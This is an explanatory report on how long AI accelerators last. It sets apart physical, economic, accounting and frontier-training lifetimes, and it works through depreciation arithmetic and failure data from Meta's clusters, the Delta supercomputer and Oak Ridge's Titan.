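# How Long AI Accelerators Last, and the Dispute over Their Depreciation

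## Four meanings of a chip's lifetime

An AI accelerator is a data-center chip built for the arithmetic in AI models, mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers use them for training, the long computation that fits a model to its data, and for inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests. Large technology companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on these chips and the buildings that house them, and since 2025 investors, accountants and suppliers have argued publicly about how long the chips last. Their estimates range from one year to ten, partly because they disagree and partly because they use "lifetime" in at least four senses.

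### Chips, servers, racks and their owners

An accelerator sits in a server, a computer that also contains ordinary processors, memory and network connections. Operators stack servers in tall cabinets called racks. When Nvidia's A100 chip came out, the server maker Supermicro (2020) offered it in a chassis four rack units high, or about 18 centimeters. In Nvidia's newest systems, the whole rack is one machine. The NVL72 joins 72 GPUs of the Rubin generation with Nvidia's own Vera processors under liquid cooling, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia says Vera Rubin is in full production*. The distinction between chip, server and rack affects any count of years, because a technician can replace one faulty chip and keep the server, and companies usually state an accounting life for servers in general, not for the chips inside them.

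Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Data-center operators of this size are usually called hyperscalers. Neoclouds are younger companies whose main business is renting out accelerators. One of them, CoreWeave, took in $2.58 billion in the second quarter of 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity*). Buyers other than hyperscalers make up a large part of the market. In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data-center products and everyone else bought $47.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

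What outsiders can learn about a chip also depends on who owns it. A neocloud rents its chips by the hour, so old chips have a market price. The accounting professor Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that Meta does not rent computing power to outsiders. Only Meta can see what an old chip earns inside its advertising business.

### Nvidia's generations

Nvidia names each family of chips after a scientist or mathematician. On May 14, 2020, NVIDIA (2020) announced that the A100, the first chip of the Ampere family, was in full production and shipping worldwide. Its predecessor, the V100, dated from May 2017, according to PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Introduces 7nm Ampere A100 Tensor Core GPU* (2020). Next came Hopper, whose main chip is the H100. The price history in Zeoli's *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (2026) shows that customers were renting H100s by the summer of 2023.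 Blackwell followed, and CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts that the company had delivered Blackwell systems at scale in the second quarter of 2025, according to MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q2 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*. Rubin's first production shipments came in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. Nvidia thus brought out three new families in the little over six years between the first A100 and Rubin shipments, or about one every two years.

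Announcements can come well before deliveries. According to GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, announced in January 2026 that Rubin was in production, and repeated the claim in March and at the Computex trade show around the start of June. Measuring a Rubin chip's lifetime from the January announcement would add at least half a year before a customer could use it.

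### The four lifetimes

Physical life is the time until a chip fails and nobody repairs it. Many faults stop a computing job without ending the chip's life, since a restart may clear them.

Economic life is the time during which using a chip earns its owner more than retiring or replacing it would. It cannot outlast the chip's physical life, but it can end much earlier. It depends largely on things outside the chip: the rent customers will pay, the price of electricity, and what a newer chip could do with the same space and power. It can lengthen during a shortage and shorten in a glut, even if the hardware hasn't changed. Identical chips may also have different economic lives if one owner has cheaper power or less demanding work. theCUBE Research describes a "value cascade," in which a chip spends its first two years training large models, the next two on demanding inference for live users,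 and years five and six on batch jobs that nobody is waiting for. The cascade is a scheme rather than a measurement, but it explains how a chip could remain worth using after it is no longer used for training.

Accounting life, which company filings call "useful life," is the number of years over which a company spreads a chip's cost in its accounts. Managers estimate it, and US rules require the estimate to reflect how their company expects to use the equipment. *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (National Law Review, 2025) explains that two companies with similar hardware can choose different lives and both comply, because their workloads, cooling systems and buildings differ. Depreciation starts only when the company puts the equipment into service, so servers waiting in an unfinished data center do not depreciate in the accounts, even as newer designs reach the market.

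Frontier-training life describes a chip design rather than an individual chip. Epoch AI measures it from the design's public release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, and counts a model as frontier if it is among the ten largest by training computation when it appears. Because developers could always train another frontier model on an old design, Epoch treats this life as over only after more than seven months without one; 95% of past gaps between frontier models on the same recent design were no longer than that. The measure slightly overstates the lifetime because developers publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it. It is also a poor guide to the life of chips bought late, since a company that bought A100s in 2023, for example, got new chips of a three-year-old design.

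### Straight-line depreciation

Suppose a company buys an accelerator for $30,000 and expects it to be worth nothing at the end of its accounting life. The company spreads the cost over that life instead of recording it all as an expense on the day of purchase. Straight-line depreciation, the usual method, charges the same amount every year, so the annual expense is $10,000 if the accounting life is three years and $5,000 if it is six.

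The chip's book value is the part of its cost that the company has not yet charged. After three years, book value is zero on the three-year schedule and $15,000 on the six-year schedule. The longer schedule makes pre-tax profit $5,000 higher in each of those years and $5,000 lower in each of the next three. The total charge is $30,000 either way, and the company paid the cash at the start. Book value is not an estimate of the chip's resale price, because depreciation spreads a past cost, as Rajgopal stresses, and does not track the market price.

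A company may revise its estimate of a chip's life partway through. Suppose it starts with a four-year life, charging $7,500 a year, and decides after two years that the chip will be useful for six years in total. The remaining $15,000 is then spread over four years, so the annual expense falls by half, to $3,750, even though the chip has not changed. US rules treat such a revision as a change in estimate rather than the correction of an error, provided the company can support it with evidence.

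The rules also allow depreciation methods other than a straight line, as long as they are systematic and rational, according to the National Law Review. Some of these methods charge more in the early years, such as sum-of-years-digits, which Zeoli favors for GPUs because they earn most of their money when new. For a six-year life, the company adds the digits from one to six, which makes 21, and charges 6/21 of the cost in the first year, 5/21 in the second, and so on down to 1/21. For the $30,000 accelerator, that means about $8,570 in year one and $1,430 in year six. Two companies that both expect a chip to last six years can therefore report different profits from it in a given year.

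### One A100, bought in 2020

The four lifetimes can end at different times, as with an A100 that a cloud company bought in 2020 and put to work at once. By late 2026 the design's frontier-training life was probably over, and so was the chip's accounting life on any schedule of six years or less. If the chip still worked, its physical life was not over, and its economic life may not have been either.

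Epoch AI assumes that nobody will train another frontier model on the A100, though it grants that the possibility is hard to rule out. Less ambitious training on the chip continued for longer. Epoch AI separately counts "notable" models, a looser category for highly cited or state-of-the-art systems. By its count, 85 were trained on the A100, more than on any other chip, and the last dates from early 2025.

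The end of the accounting life depended on the buyer. A company that chose four years would have charged the whole cost by 2024, and one that chose six years by 2026. A company might also have switched from the shorter schedule to the longer one partway through, since many large technology companies lengthened the accounting lives of their servers between 2020 and 2024.

Rents give some evidence of a chip's economic life. Zeoli puts the hourly rent for a six-year-old A100 at $1.02 to $1.58 and the cash cost of running it at about $0.40, nearly all of it for data center space. If those newsletter figures are right, the owner does better by running the chip than by switching it off. But where space and power are scarce, the owner might do better still by replacing the A100 with a newer chip, so comparing rent with running cost isn't enough to determine whether its economic life is over.

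A chip's physical life is the hardest of the four to observe. When a chip has run for six years, its owner knows it can last that long, but not how much longer it will run. If the owner retires it while it still works, nobody will ever find out.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an October 2026 interview that Meta would probably keep using its GPUs for a while after it had fully depreciated them (quoted in Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*).

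### The dispute

Critics say the companies overestimate the useful life of their chips. Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a Princeton University essay from October 2025, put it at one to three years, while companies spread the cost over five to six. A month later, the investor Michael Burry accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits on the same grounds. Nvidia replied that its customers' depreciation schedules of four to six years are based on observed use and longevity. It also pointed to a secondary market where buyers use older chips for inference and other jobs, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). A year later, Huang said that what people once took for a four-year cycle was probably eight years or more, as Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports.

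These positions sometimes concern different meanings of lifetime. Kshirsagar gives two reasons for his estimate of one to three years. Heat and electrical stress shorten the physical life of heavily used GPUs, and Blackwell chips, which run inference several times faster than the H100, shorten the economic life of older chips even if those never break. Nvidia's point about resale also concerns economic life, but it counts a chip's years with every owner, whereas the accounting life covers only the years for which the present owner expects to use it. A company that sells its servers after three years should depreciate them over three years and allow for the resale price, even if the next owner will run them for three more.

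Some banks and credit investors count on only three to four years when they lend against GPUs, while Nvidia argues that its most advanced chips can bring in revenue for up to a decade, according to Mint's *Nvidia wants AI chips to become fungible asset*, which draws on Reuters reporting. A lender needs to know how much the chips would sell for if the borrower defaulted, and that can be far less than they earn in use. A lender may therefore reasonably plan on four years for a chip that its owner expects to run for eight.

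Seven kinds of evidence are available, and none of them covers all four lifetimes.

| Evidence | Lifetime it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Failure records from running clusters | Physical | Many recorded faults do not end a chip's life |
| Survival of whole fleets | Physical; partly economic | Owners also retire chips that still work |
| Statements by operators, vendors and insiders | Any, depending on the speaker | Speakers have interests and seldom define their terms |
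| Company accounts | Accounting | Managers' estimates, usually for servers in general |
| Rental and resale prices | Economic | Shortages and gluts move them |
| Models of when to replace a chip | Economic | Results depend on assumed prices for power and new chips |
| Records of which chips trained which models | Frontier-training | Silent on inference, where old chips may go |

Evidence about one lifetime sometimes supports a conclusion about another, though usually in one direction only. If customers pay to rent six-year-old chips, those chips must still work, so rental records set a minimum for physical life. But a working chip may be past its economic life, because its owner may be losing money on it or wasting a slot that a newer chip could fill. Nor does a working chip show that its depreciation schedule is right. Some defend long schedules by pointing to old hardware still in use,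 but Rajgopal argues that a schedule also has to match the years in which the chip brings in revenue. A chip can run for eight years and earn most of its revenue in the first three.

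## Failure rates measured in running clusters

In a large training job, thousands of accelerators work in sync, and a fault in one can stop all the others. Operators therefore track hardware faults closely, and some have published their records. These records are the most direct evidence of how long AI accelerators physically last, but most of them count interrupted jobs rather than chips that failed permanently.

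### Interruptions, errors and replacements

An interruption is a fault that stops a running job, whether or not a chip has to be replaced. *TrainMover* (2024), a paper on software that keeps training going when machines drop out, also counts planned stops for driver updates and security patches. After an interruption, the job usually resumes from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the partly trained model, so the operator loses only the work done since then.

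The mean time between errors is the total running time divided by the number of errors. The mean time to failure is calculated the same way, with failures instead of errors. If 1,000 chips run for 1,000 hours and log ten errors in total, the mean time between errors is 100 hours for the whole system and 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years, per chip. Neither number is a chip's lifetime, since no chip in the example ran for more than six weeks. The eleven-year figure means only that errors were rare during those weeks.

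An annualized failure rate is the share of chips that would fail in a year if the observed rate continued. If 1% of chips fail in 73 days, the annualized rate is 5%. This rate alone doesn't show how long chips last on average, because it may change as they age. Similarly, if one in 1,000 thirty-year-olds dies in a given year, it doesn't follow that people live for 1,000 years on average, because the death rate rises with age.

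A permanent replacement means the operator removes a chip for good and installs another. This count is the most direct evidence of how long chips physically last, but estimating a lifetime from it requires tracking the chips until a large share have been replaced.

### The Llama 3 calculation

The best-known estimate of how often H100s fail derives from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on a family of language models. Meta trained the largest of them on up to 16,384 H100s. During a 54-day stretch the job stopped 466 times. Of these interruptions, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. Meta put 148 of the unexpected ones down to faulty GPUs and another 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor. Together they make 220, and the usual calculation runs as follows:

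220 ÷ 16,384 = 1.34% in 54 days

1.34% × 365 ÷ 54 = 9.1% a year

The counts for the 18 causes in Meta's table add up to 419, but one percentage does not match its count. The table lists the 148 faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 is 35.3% of 419. The mistake is probably in the percentage rather than the count, because the printed percentages add up to only about 95%. The same mistake seems to affect the text's figure of 58.7% for the share of unexpected interruptions caused by GPU problems of all kinds. The table's counts give 268 such interruptions, or 64%. Using all 268 would raise the annualized rate to 11%, while using only the 148 faulty GPUs would lower it to 6%.

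If chips can return to service after a reset or repair, 9% is an upper bound on the replacements that followed these 220 interruptions. The count includes interruptions from chips that later recovered, and a chip that stops the job three times before a technician removes it counts three times. For example, if the 220 interruptions came from 150 chips, and 100 of those worked normally after a reset, Meta would have replaced 50 chips, or about 2% a year.

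The paper reports that staff had to intervene significantly only three times in the 54 days and that automation handled the other interruptions. Software can restart a job on other servers while the faulty one waits for a technician, and Meta's cluster had about 24,000 GPUs, more than the job used. The small number of interventions therefore isn't evidence that nearly all the chips recovered.

The true replacement rate could be higher than the calculation suggests, for two reasons. First, operators also replace chips that never stopped a job, for instance because they run too slowly and hold up the others. Second, 16,384 was the maximum number of chips, and one of the training configurations in the paper used 8,192. If the job spent part of the 54 days in that configuration, the same number of interruptions came from fewer chips on average.

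If the failure rate stays constant, the share of chips still working after *t* years is about e^(−0.091*t*). Even if each of the 220 interruptions had destroyed a different chip, 76% of the chips would survive for three years and 58% for six. This is hard to reconcile with the claim, which Kshirsagar attributes to an unnamed Google architect, that busy GPUs last three years at most. For half of a fleet to fail within two years at a constant rate, the rate would have to be about 35% a year, nearly four times the Llama 3 figure. But 54 days of data can't rule out that failures become much more common in the third year.

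Other training runs show that counting interruptions as dead chips can be misleading. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), a survey, reports one to two GPU failures a week on the 384 GPUs that trained the language model BLOOM, an annual rate of 14% to 27%. It also reports over 40 interruptions in two weeks when Meta trained its OPT model on 992 A100s. That is more than one interruption per chip per year, but the interruptions had various causes, many of them unrelated to the chips.

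### Meta's research clusters

*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers a longer period, eleven months, on two of Meta's clusters. The larger one had about 16,000 A100s and ran many kinds of work, including the training of language models. The smaller one had about 8,000 and mostly served computer-vision research. The data cover 4 million jobs and more than 150 million chip-hours, and the clusters' average utilization was 83% and 85%.

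Software checked the health of each server every five minutes. When a server failed a check, the system took it out of use, at once or after its current job ended, and kept it out until it passed. To calculate failure rates, Kokolis and colleagues looked at jobs on more than 128 GPUs. They counted a failure when a server stopped responding, or when a job failed within minutes of a critical hardware alarm. Counting each eight-GPU server as a node, the larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days and the smaller one had 2.34.

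A rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days equals 2.4 failures per server per year, or about 0.30 per GPU. The annual rate per GPU was 0.11 in the smaller cluster and 0.17 in the Llama 3 run, based on its 419 unexpected interruptions. None of these figures is the rate at which chips fail permanently, because the counts also include failures of network links, file systems and other equipment.

The study also shows how much the mean time to failure depends on the size of the job. For a job on *N* servers that each fail at a rate of *r* per day, it is 1/(*N* × *r*) days. A job on 16,384 GPUs uses 2,048 servers, so at the larger cluster's rate of 6.50 failures per 1,000 node-days, it would fail about 13 times a day, or every 1.8 hours. A job on 131,072 GPUs would fail every 14 minutes, even with equally reliable chips. The observed times don't always match the formula. For jobs on 1,024 GPUs,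 the paper reports a mean of 7.9 hours, while the same failure rate would imply about 29 hours.

More important for the Llama 3 calculation, the failure rate was not constant. On the larger cluster, the 30-day average moved between about 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 node-days. Annualizing the calmest month alone would give 0.11 failures per GPU per year, and the worst month alone 0.80. In late 2023 the main cause was a bug in a driver, the software through which a computer controls its GPUs. In spring 2024 it was a new health check that took servers out of use over file-system problems. In early summer a few servers had a burst of network-link failures. New health checks tended to raise the measured rate because they revealed faults that had probably been there before. Chip ageing is not among the causes given for these swings.

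Kokolis and colleagues separate transient faults from permanent ones, which require repair or replacement, but operators often can't tell them apart from the symptom alone. For example, a memory error can come from a cosmic ray, which leaves the chip undamaged, or from a worn or defective memory part.

Some servers failed repeatedly. Meta called them lemon nodes and developed a method for identifying them from their history, including their repair tickets and how often they had caused jobs to fail. It identified 40 servers, or 1.2% of the larger cluster and 1.7% of the smaller one. GPUs were the root cause in 28% of cases and ordinary memory modules in 21%. After Meta began removing these servers, the failure rate of large jobs fell from 14% to 4%. If failures on the Llama 3 cluster were concentrated in a similar way, the 220 GPU interruptions there came from considerably fewer than 220 chips.

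Technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often on the larger cluster as on the smaller one, which is close to the gap in failure rates, though the ratio doesn't show how many chips either cluster lost. Kokolis and colleagues think the larger cluster's workloads may have put more stress on the chips. If so, identical chips could have quite different physical lives at two companies, which would give some support to companies that cite their workloads to justify different accounting lives.

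### Errors and replacements on Delta

The best source for this is a study of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) counted errors and replacements on the same chips. They extracted serious GPU errors from the system logs and counted identical messages from one GPU within five seconds as a single error. The rates in this table are calculated from their counts.

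| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 448 | 608 |
| Period | 895 days | 146 days |
| Errors | 14,821 | 1,821 |
| Errors per chip per year | 13.5 | 7.5 |
| Chips replaced | 4 | 2 |
| Replacements, annualized | 0.36% | 0.82% |

The A100s had one error every 1.4 hours across the system, but in almost two and a half years the staff replaced only four of the GPUs, or one for every 3,700 errors. They replaced all four because the GPUs would no longer start up.

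The A100's most troublesome part, a small helper processor that takes over some of the driver's work, shows why the two counts differ so much. It failed to respond 3,857 times, and in over 99% of cases the GPU then became unusable or the same error recurred. Such a failure ends the job and requires a reset or a reboot, but not a new chip. In one incident the server was out of service for 23 hours because staff had to clear its remaining jobs before restarting it. The H100s had only three such errors, which Cui and colleagues attribute partly to better drivers and partly to tighter integration of the GPU with the server's main processor.

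The H100's annualized replacement rate is more than twice the A100's, but it is based on only two replaced chips. Because the counts are so small, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 0.1% to 0.9% a year for the A100 and 0.1% to 3% for the H100. The replacements alone therefore don't show that the H100 is less durable.

Cui and colleagues have a better argument that the H100's memory is weak. GPUs can correct a single flipped bit, but not some larger errors. Delta's H100s had one uncorrectable memory error per 88,768 chip-hours, against one per 283,271 for the A100s. Most of the gap comes from the H100s having more memory, 96 gigabytes against the A100s' 40. After an uncorrectable error, the chip tries to replace the faulty row of memory with a spare one. It can do this at most 512 times, a limit that Nvidia did not raise for the H100's larger memory. Eight times, an H100 had no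 suitable spare row left, which never happened with the A100s. Staff replaced two H100s, both of which had memory faults of this kind.

The Llama 3 record doesn't show the same weakness. Meta's H100s had 72 memory interruptions in about 21 million chip-hours, or one per 295,000, which is about as good as Delta's A100s. The comparison is rough because Meta counted interruptions rather than logged errors, and it may have listed some memory faults under "faulty GPU." Still, it is a reason not to generalize from one supercomputer's H100s.

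Delta's GPUs are also used less heavily than those in a cluster that trains large models around the clock. An earlier version of the study reported utilization of about 51% for its A100s and 20% for its H100s, which were still new. A replacement rate below 1% is therefore good evidence that almost all moderately used A100s survive their first two years or so, but a company that runs its chips constantly at full load could lose more.

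### Spare capacity

In the Delta study, Cui and colleagues also estimate that a large training job may need 5% to 20% more GPUs than it uses at any one time. This range measures spare capacity, though readers can easily mistake it for a loss rate. It comes from a simulation of a month-long job in which every GPU has to work for the job to make progress. With 800 GPUs, a 1% chance of a GPU failure per hour and 40 minutes to recover from each failure, the operator needs 160 extra GPUs, or 20%. If recovery takes five minutes, 5% is enough. A later version of the paper mentions only the 5%.

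The extra GPUs stand in for others that are restarting or waiting for repair, and most of those come back. The simulation probably also overstates the problem. Its failure rates come from the Delta logs and rest on the cautious assumption that every GPU error takes down its server, but some errors didn't harm any job. For example, roughly half of the jobs that met an error in the links between GPUs still finished.

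Practice is near the lower end of the range. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training an open model on 60 servers with 480 GPUs, with four more servers, or just under 7%, in reserve. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and the team then swapped in a reserve server and restarted the job from the latest checkpoint.

Spares raise the owner's cost per hour of useful computing because they bring in no revenue while idle. This makes the fleet less profitable but doesn't shorten the physical life of any chip.

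### Blackwell

The failure rates that Meta and the Delta team measured on A100s and H100s may not apply to Blackwell GPUs. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a training run on 504 GPUs, cites documentation that lists up to 192 gigabytes of memory for a Blackwell GPU, twice as much as Delta's H100s have. If uncorrectable errors were as frequent per gigabyte as on those H100s, a GPU with that much memory would have one about every 44,000 hours, or five years. This is an extrapolation, and most such errors don't end a chip's life. On Delta's H100s, row replacement and other safeguards limited the damage in 92% of cases.

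The chip analyst Dylan Patel supposedly gave a much more alarming figure, a 15% return rate for early Blackwell systems. The figure is second-hand, and it is of little use unless we know what he counted and over what period.

The share of faulty GPUs implied by a 15% return rate depends on whether the rate counts GPUs or racks. Kokolis and colleagues expected Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell system, to change the unit of repair from a server to a rack. Suppose that customers return a unit whenever at least one GPU in it is faulty, and that faults are independent. If 15% of individual GPUs come back, then 15% are faulty. If 15% of racks with 72 GPUs come back, the share *p* of faulty GPUs solves 1 − (1 − *p*)^72 = 0.15, so only about 0.23% are faulty. Customers could also return a rack because of leaking coolant or bad cables, even if every GPU in it works. A supplier can repair a returned unit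 and ship it again, so even a confirmed 15% return rate would not mean that 15% of the chips were lost.

### Early failures and wear-out

High return rates on new machines would in any case be weak evidence of how often the same machines fail in their fifth year. Many kinds of equipment fail often when new, settle into a low and fairly steady failure rate, and then fail more often again as they age. Engineers call this pattern the bathtub curve, after the shape of its graph.

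Early-life failures come from manufacturing defects and installation mistakes. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models trained on a brand-new cluster, cites the cluster's newness as a reason to expect more faulty GPUs. Operators can find many of the bad chips by testing a cluster before opening it to users. In the flat middle period, failures are mostly random, and a constant annual rate is a reasonable approximation. Wear-out begins when gradual damage adds up. For example, repeated heating and cooling can spoil the electrical contact between a GPU and its circuit board, which Cui and colleagues mention as a cause of GPUs dropping off the system.

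A short study can miss wear-out completely. Two fleets could both lose chips at a rate of 1% a year for the first two years, leaving each with 98% of its chips working. If the rate then stays at 1% in one fleet but doubles every year in the other, reaching 16% in the sixth year, the first fleet will still have 94% of its chips after six years and the second will have 73%.

The H100s in the 54-day Llama 3 run were fairly new, since customers could rent the chip by the summer of 2023 and Meta's paper came out in July 2024. The run's data probably mix early-life failures with failures from the start of the middle period. Meta's research clusters were older, but none of their chips was much more than four years old, because the A100 first shipped in May 2020 and the study's data end in the summer of 2024. Most of the failures Kokolis and colleagues observed therefore belong to the middle period,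 though aging may have contributed to some of the lemon nodes.

Delta's A100 data cover almost two and a half years of regular operation and exclude the testing phase before it, when early failures are most likely. The H100 data cover only the first 146 days of operation. Age could therefore explain part of the difference between the two chips on Delta, and the H100's replacement rate may fall as the weak chips fail and are replaced.

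None of these studies follows its chips into a fifth or sixth year, the years that the critics and the companies dispute. Only an operator that runs the same GPUs that long, as Oak Ridge National Laboratory did in its Titan supercomputer, can measure how many survive.

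## How long whole fleets have lasted

Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, ran on 18,688 Nvidia K20X GPUs. It became the world's fastest supercomputer in November 2012, and the laboratory set its shutdown for August 1, 2019, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019). Staff logged when each GPU entered service, where it was installed, and when and why it was removed. Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues published these records, which cover more than 100,000 years of combined GPU service, and analyzed them in *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020).

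### Survival curves

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to follow patients over many years, suits records of this kind. Each chip has a start date, an end date and a reason for the end. Many chips leave the record before failing, because the owner removes them in working order or the study ends while they are still running. Statisticians call these chips censored, meaning that their full lifetimes are known only to be longer than the time on record.

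Suppose a company starts ten chips on the same day. One fails after two years. The company sells two working chips after three years, one more chip fails after four and another after five, and the other five are still running when the study ends after six. If the two sold chips count as failures, six-year survival is 50%. If they count as survivors, it is 70%, although nobody knows whether they lasted that long. The Kaplan–Meier method, which is the usual way to estimate survival, includes them only up to the day of the sale. At each failure it takes the share of the chips still on record that got through, and it multiplies these shares together:

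9/10 × 6/7 × 5/6 = 64%

Plotted against time, the running product is the survival curve. It starts at 100% and steps down at every failure.

The method assumes that chips removed early would have failed about as often as those that stayed. If the company sold those two chips because they had begun to produce errors, the true survival rate is probably below 64%. This assumption matters a lot for Titan.

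### Titan's good years

Titan failed its acceptance tests in early 2013 because of faulty solder. It had to complete 95% of its work in a 14-day series of stress tests but completed only 92% to 93%, according to HotHardware's *Solder Problems Trip Up Titan Supercomputer, Delay Final Certification*.

After that, the GPUs failed less often than projected. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell and colleagues, 2018) reports that the laboratory had projected one failure a day, but the actual rate for about the first two years was one a week. That is 52 a year among 18,688 GPUs, or about 0.28%. The Delta supercomputer's staff replaced its A100s at almost the same rate, 0.36% a year, over a similar period. The two rates measure slightly different things, since Titan's counts failures that killed a job and Delta's counts replaced chips.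 Even so, in early 2015 Titan's record would have given an engineer about as much reason to expect a long life from its GPUs as Delta's record gives for the A100.

Failures began to rise in July 2015. Uncorrectable memory errors killed 58 jobs in 2015 and 47 in the first two months of 2016. The laboratory recognized the scale of the problem only after heavy losses in April 2016. At the peak, Titan lost an average of 12 nodes (small computers with one GPU each) a day, 84 times the earlier rate. A year of losses at that rate would have equaled 23% of its GPUs.

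Part of the delay came from the removal procedure. A healthy GPU can have an occasional memory error, so staff removed a GPU only after several errors. A failing GPU could therefore ruin several jobs before staff removed it. Because healthy GPUs also have errors, the loss of 12 nodes a day did not mean that 12 GPUs had died.

### A corroded resistor

In late 2016 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Nvidia and the machine's builder, Cray, traced the failures to a manufacturing fault on the card that carries the GPU, not in the GPU itself. According to the laboratory's summary of *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on the circuit board. (The laboratory dates the failures from 2016, but Zimmer and colleagues date the first increase from mid-2015.) The resistor was hard to repair, so technicians had to replace the whole module. Under the definition used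 here, thousands of GPUs that still worked therefore reached the end of their physical life.

Nvidia no longer made the K20X and had not planned for enough spare parts to cover failures on this scale. At first the laboratory expected to replace only some of the GPUs. It had replaced about 8,500 by early 2017 and 9,500, or 51% of the machine's GPUs, by July of that year, after Nvidia and its partners found or built more. A predictive model from Nvidia selected which GPUs to replace based on their age, position in the room and exposure to heat. At the peak of the failures, the model identified over 90% of the GPUs that later failed.

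Many of the 9,500 GPUs removed had not failed. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports 4,220 failures among the 19,319 GPUs that entered Titan before 2016. Even if the laboratory had replaced all of those by July 2017, more than half of the GPUs it removed would have had no recorded failure. Counting replacements would therefore greatly overstate how many GPUs broke.

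Afterwards Titan had 9,500 newer GPUs and 9,188 older ones. Zimmer and colleagues put the failure rate at about one node a day for the newer GPUs and five a day for the older ones. At those rates, a job on 4,000 newer GPUs would run for 57 hours between failures, compared with 11 hours on 4,000 older ones. The laboratory therefore changed its scheduling software so that large jobs tended to get the newer GPUs, while small jobs and jobs that needed no GPU went to the older ones. This resembles the "value cascade", in which old chips move to less demanding work, but the laboratory did it because of reliability rather than speed.

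### Heat and age

Titan drew in cold air at the floor and blew it upward through three cages of GPUs in each cabinet, so the top cage ran hottest. GPU lifetimes were shortest in the top cage and longest in the bottom one. Min and colleagues also found shorter lifetimes in rows near a wall, where heat probably escaped less easily than in rows next to open space. The scheduling system gave some GPUs more work than others, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory links failures to this difference in use as well.

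*Scalable Structural Estimation of Networked Infrastructure* (2026) measures how heat and age combine by modeling the monthly decision to keep or replace the GPU at each of 14,344 positions. Age counted about three times as heavily toward replacement in the top cage as in the bottom one. The data exclude replacements that were part of warranty campaigns or that the study's sources tied to manufacturing defects, which suggests that the effect was not confined to the mass replacement of 2016 and 2017. The study also found that staff were more likely to replace a GPU if another in the same cage had just failed or had been replaced a month earlier. One explanation is that a technician who already has a cage open can service several GPUs with little extra work, so here too some replacements reflect convenience rather than the condition of the chip.

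For Titan there is direct evidence of wear-out, the late rise in failures that short studies can miss. Failures in which a GPU lost its connection to the main processor were most common at an age of around 3.5 years. In the model that fits best, Min and colleagues describe the time to such a failure with a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for lifetimes, whose scale parameter is 0.20. This means the risk grows with the fourth power of age:

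risk ∝ *t*^(1/0.20 − 1) = *t*⁴

A four-year-old GPU was therefore about 16 times as likely as a two-year-old one to fail in this way within the next month. Assuming a constant annual failure rate would have been badly wrong here. But most of these GPUs went into the machine at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from age and how much from something that changed in the room around 2015, such as the air.

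### Survival at three and six years

In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the software engineer Goedecke reads survival rates off curves that Ostrouchov and colleagues plotted. Over 95% of GPUs in the bottom cage survived for three years. After six years, survival in that cage was above 90% in the best positions and above 60% in the worst.

The three-year figure agrees with the other records. At one failure a week, Titan would have lost fewer than 1% of its GPUs across all cages in two and a half years. Losses over the next six months were higher but still small compared with what followed. The worst of the failures came when the machine had been in service for about three and a half years, just after the age the figure refers to. The figure is therefore strong evidence against the claim that GPUs under steady load last three years at most, but it provides little evidence about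 the fourth year.

Goedecke looks only at the bottom cage to exclude GPUs with poor cooling. That makes sense for estimating how long the hardware can last, but an owner also pays for the GPUs in the warmer cages, which were two-thirds of Titan's total.

Six-year survival for the whole machine is harder to estimate because the laboratory took out thousands of the 19,319 older GPUs early. No failure was recorded for 78% of the older GPUs, but that is not a survival rate. *SSH-Net* (2026), a paper on predicting failure times with neural networks, simulates failures for 10,000 GPUs with the positions and installation dates of real ones on Titan. The simulation removes no working GPUs, so it gives a rough idea of survival without early removals. The shares in this table follow from the paper's figures for the two main types of failure.

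| Date | Simulated GPUs that have failed | Still working |
|---|---|---|
| January 1, 2017 | 10% | 90% |
| January 1, 2018 | 25% | 75% |
| January 1, 2019 | 40% | 60% |

The simulation's purpose was to compare prediction methods, so its percentages are approximate. They fit Goedecke's figures well enough, since an average survival rate of 60% after about six years is compatible with 90% in the coolest positions. A large wave of failures also shortens the average lifetime less than one might expect. If 90% of GPUs last four years, 75% last five and 60% last six, the average GPU works for at least 4.9 of the first six years.

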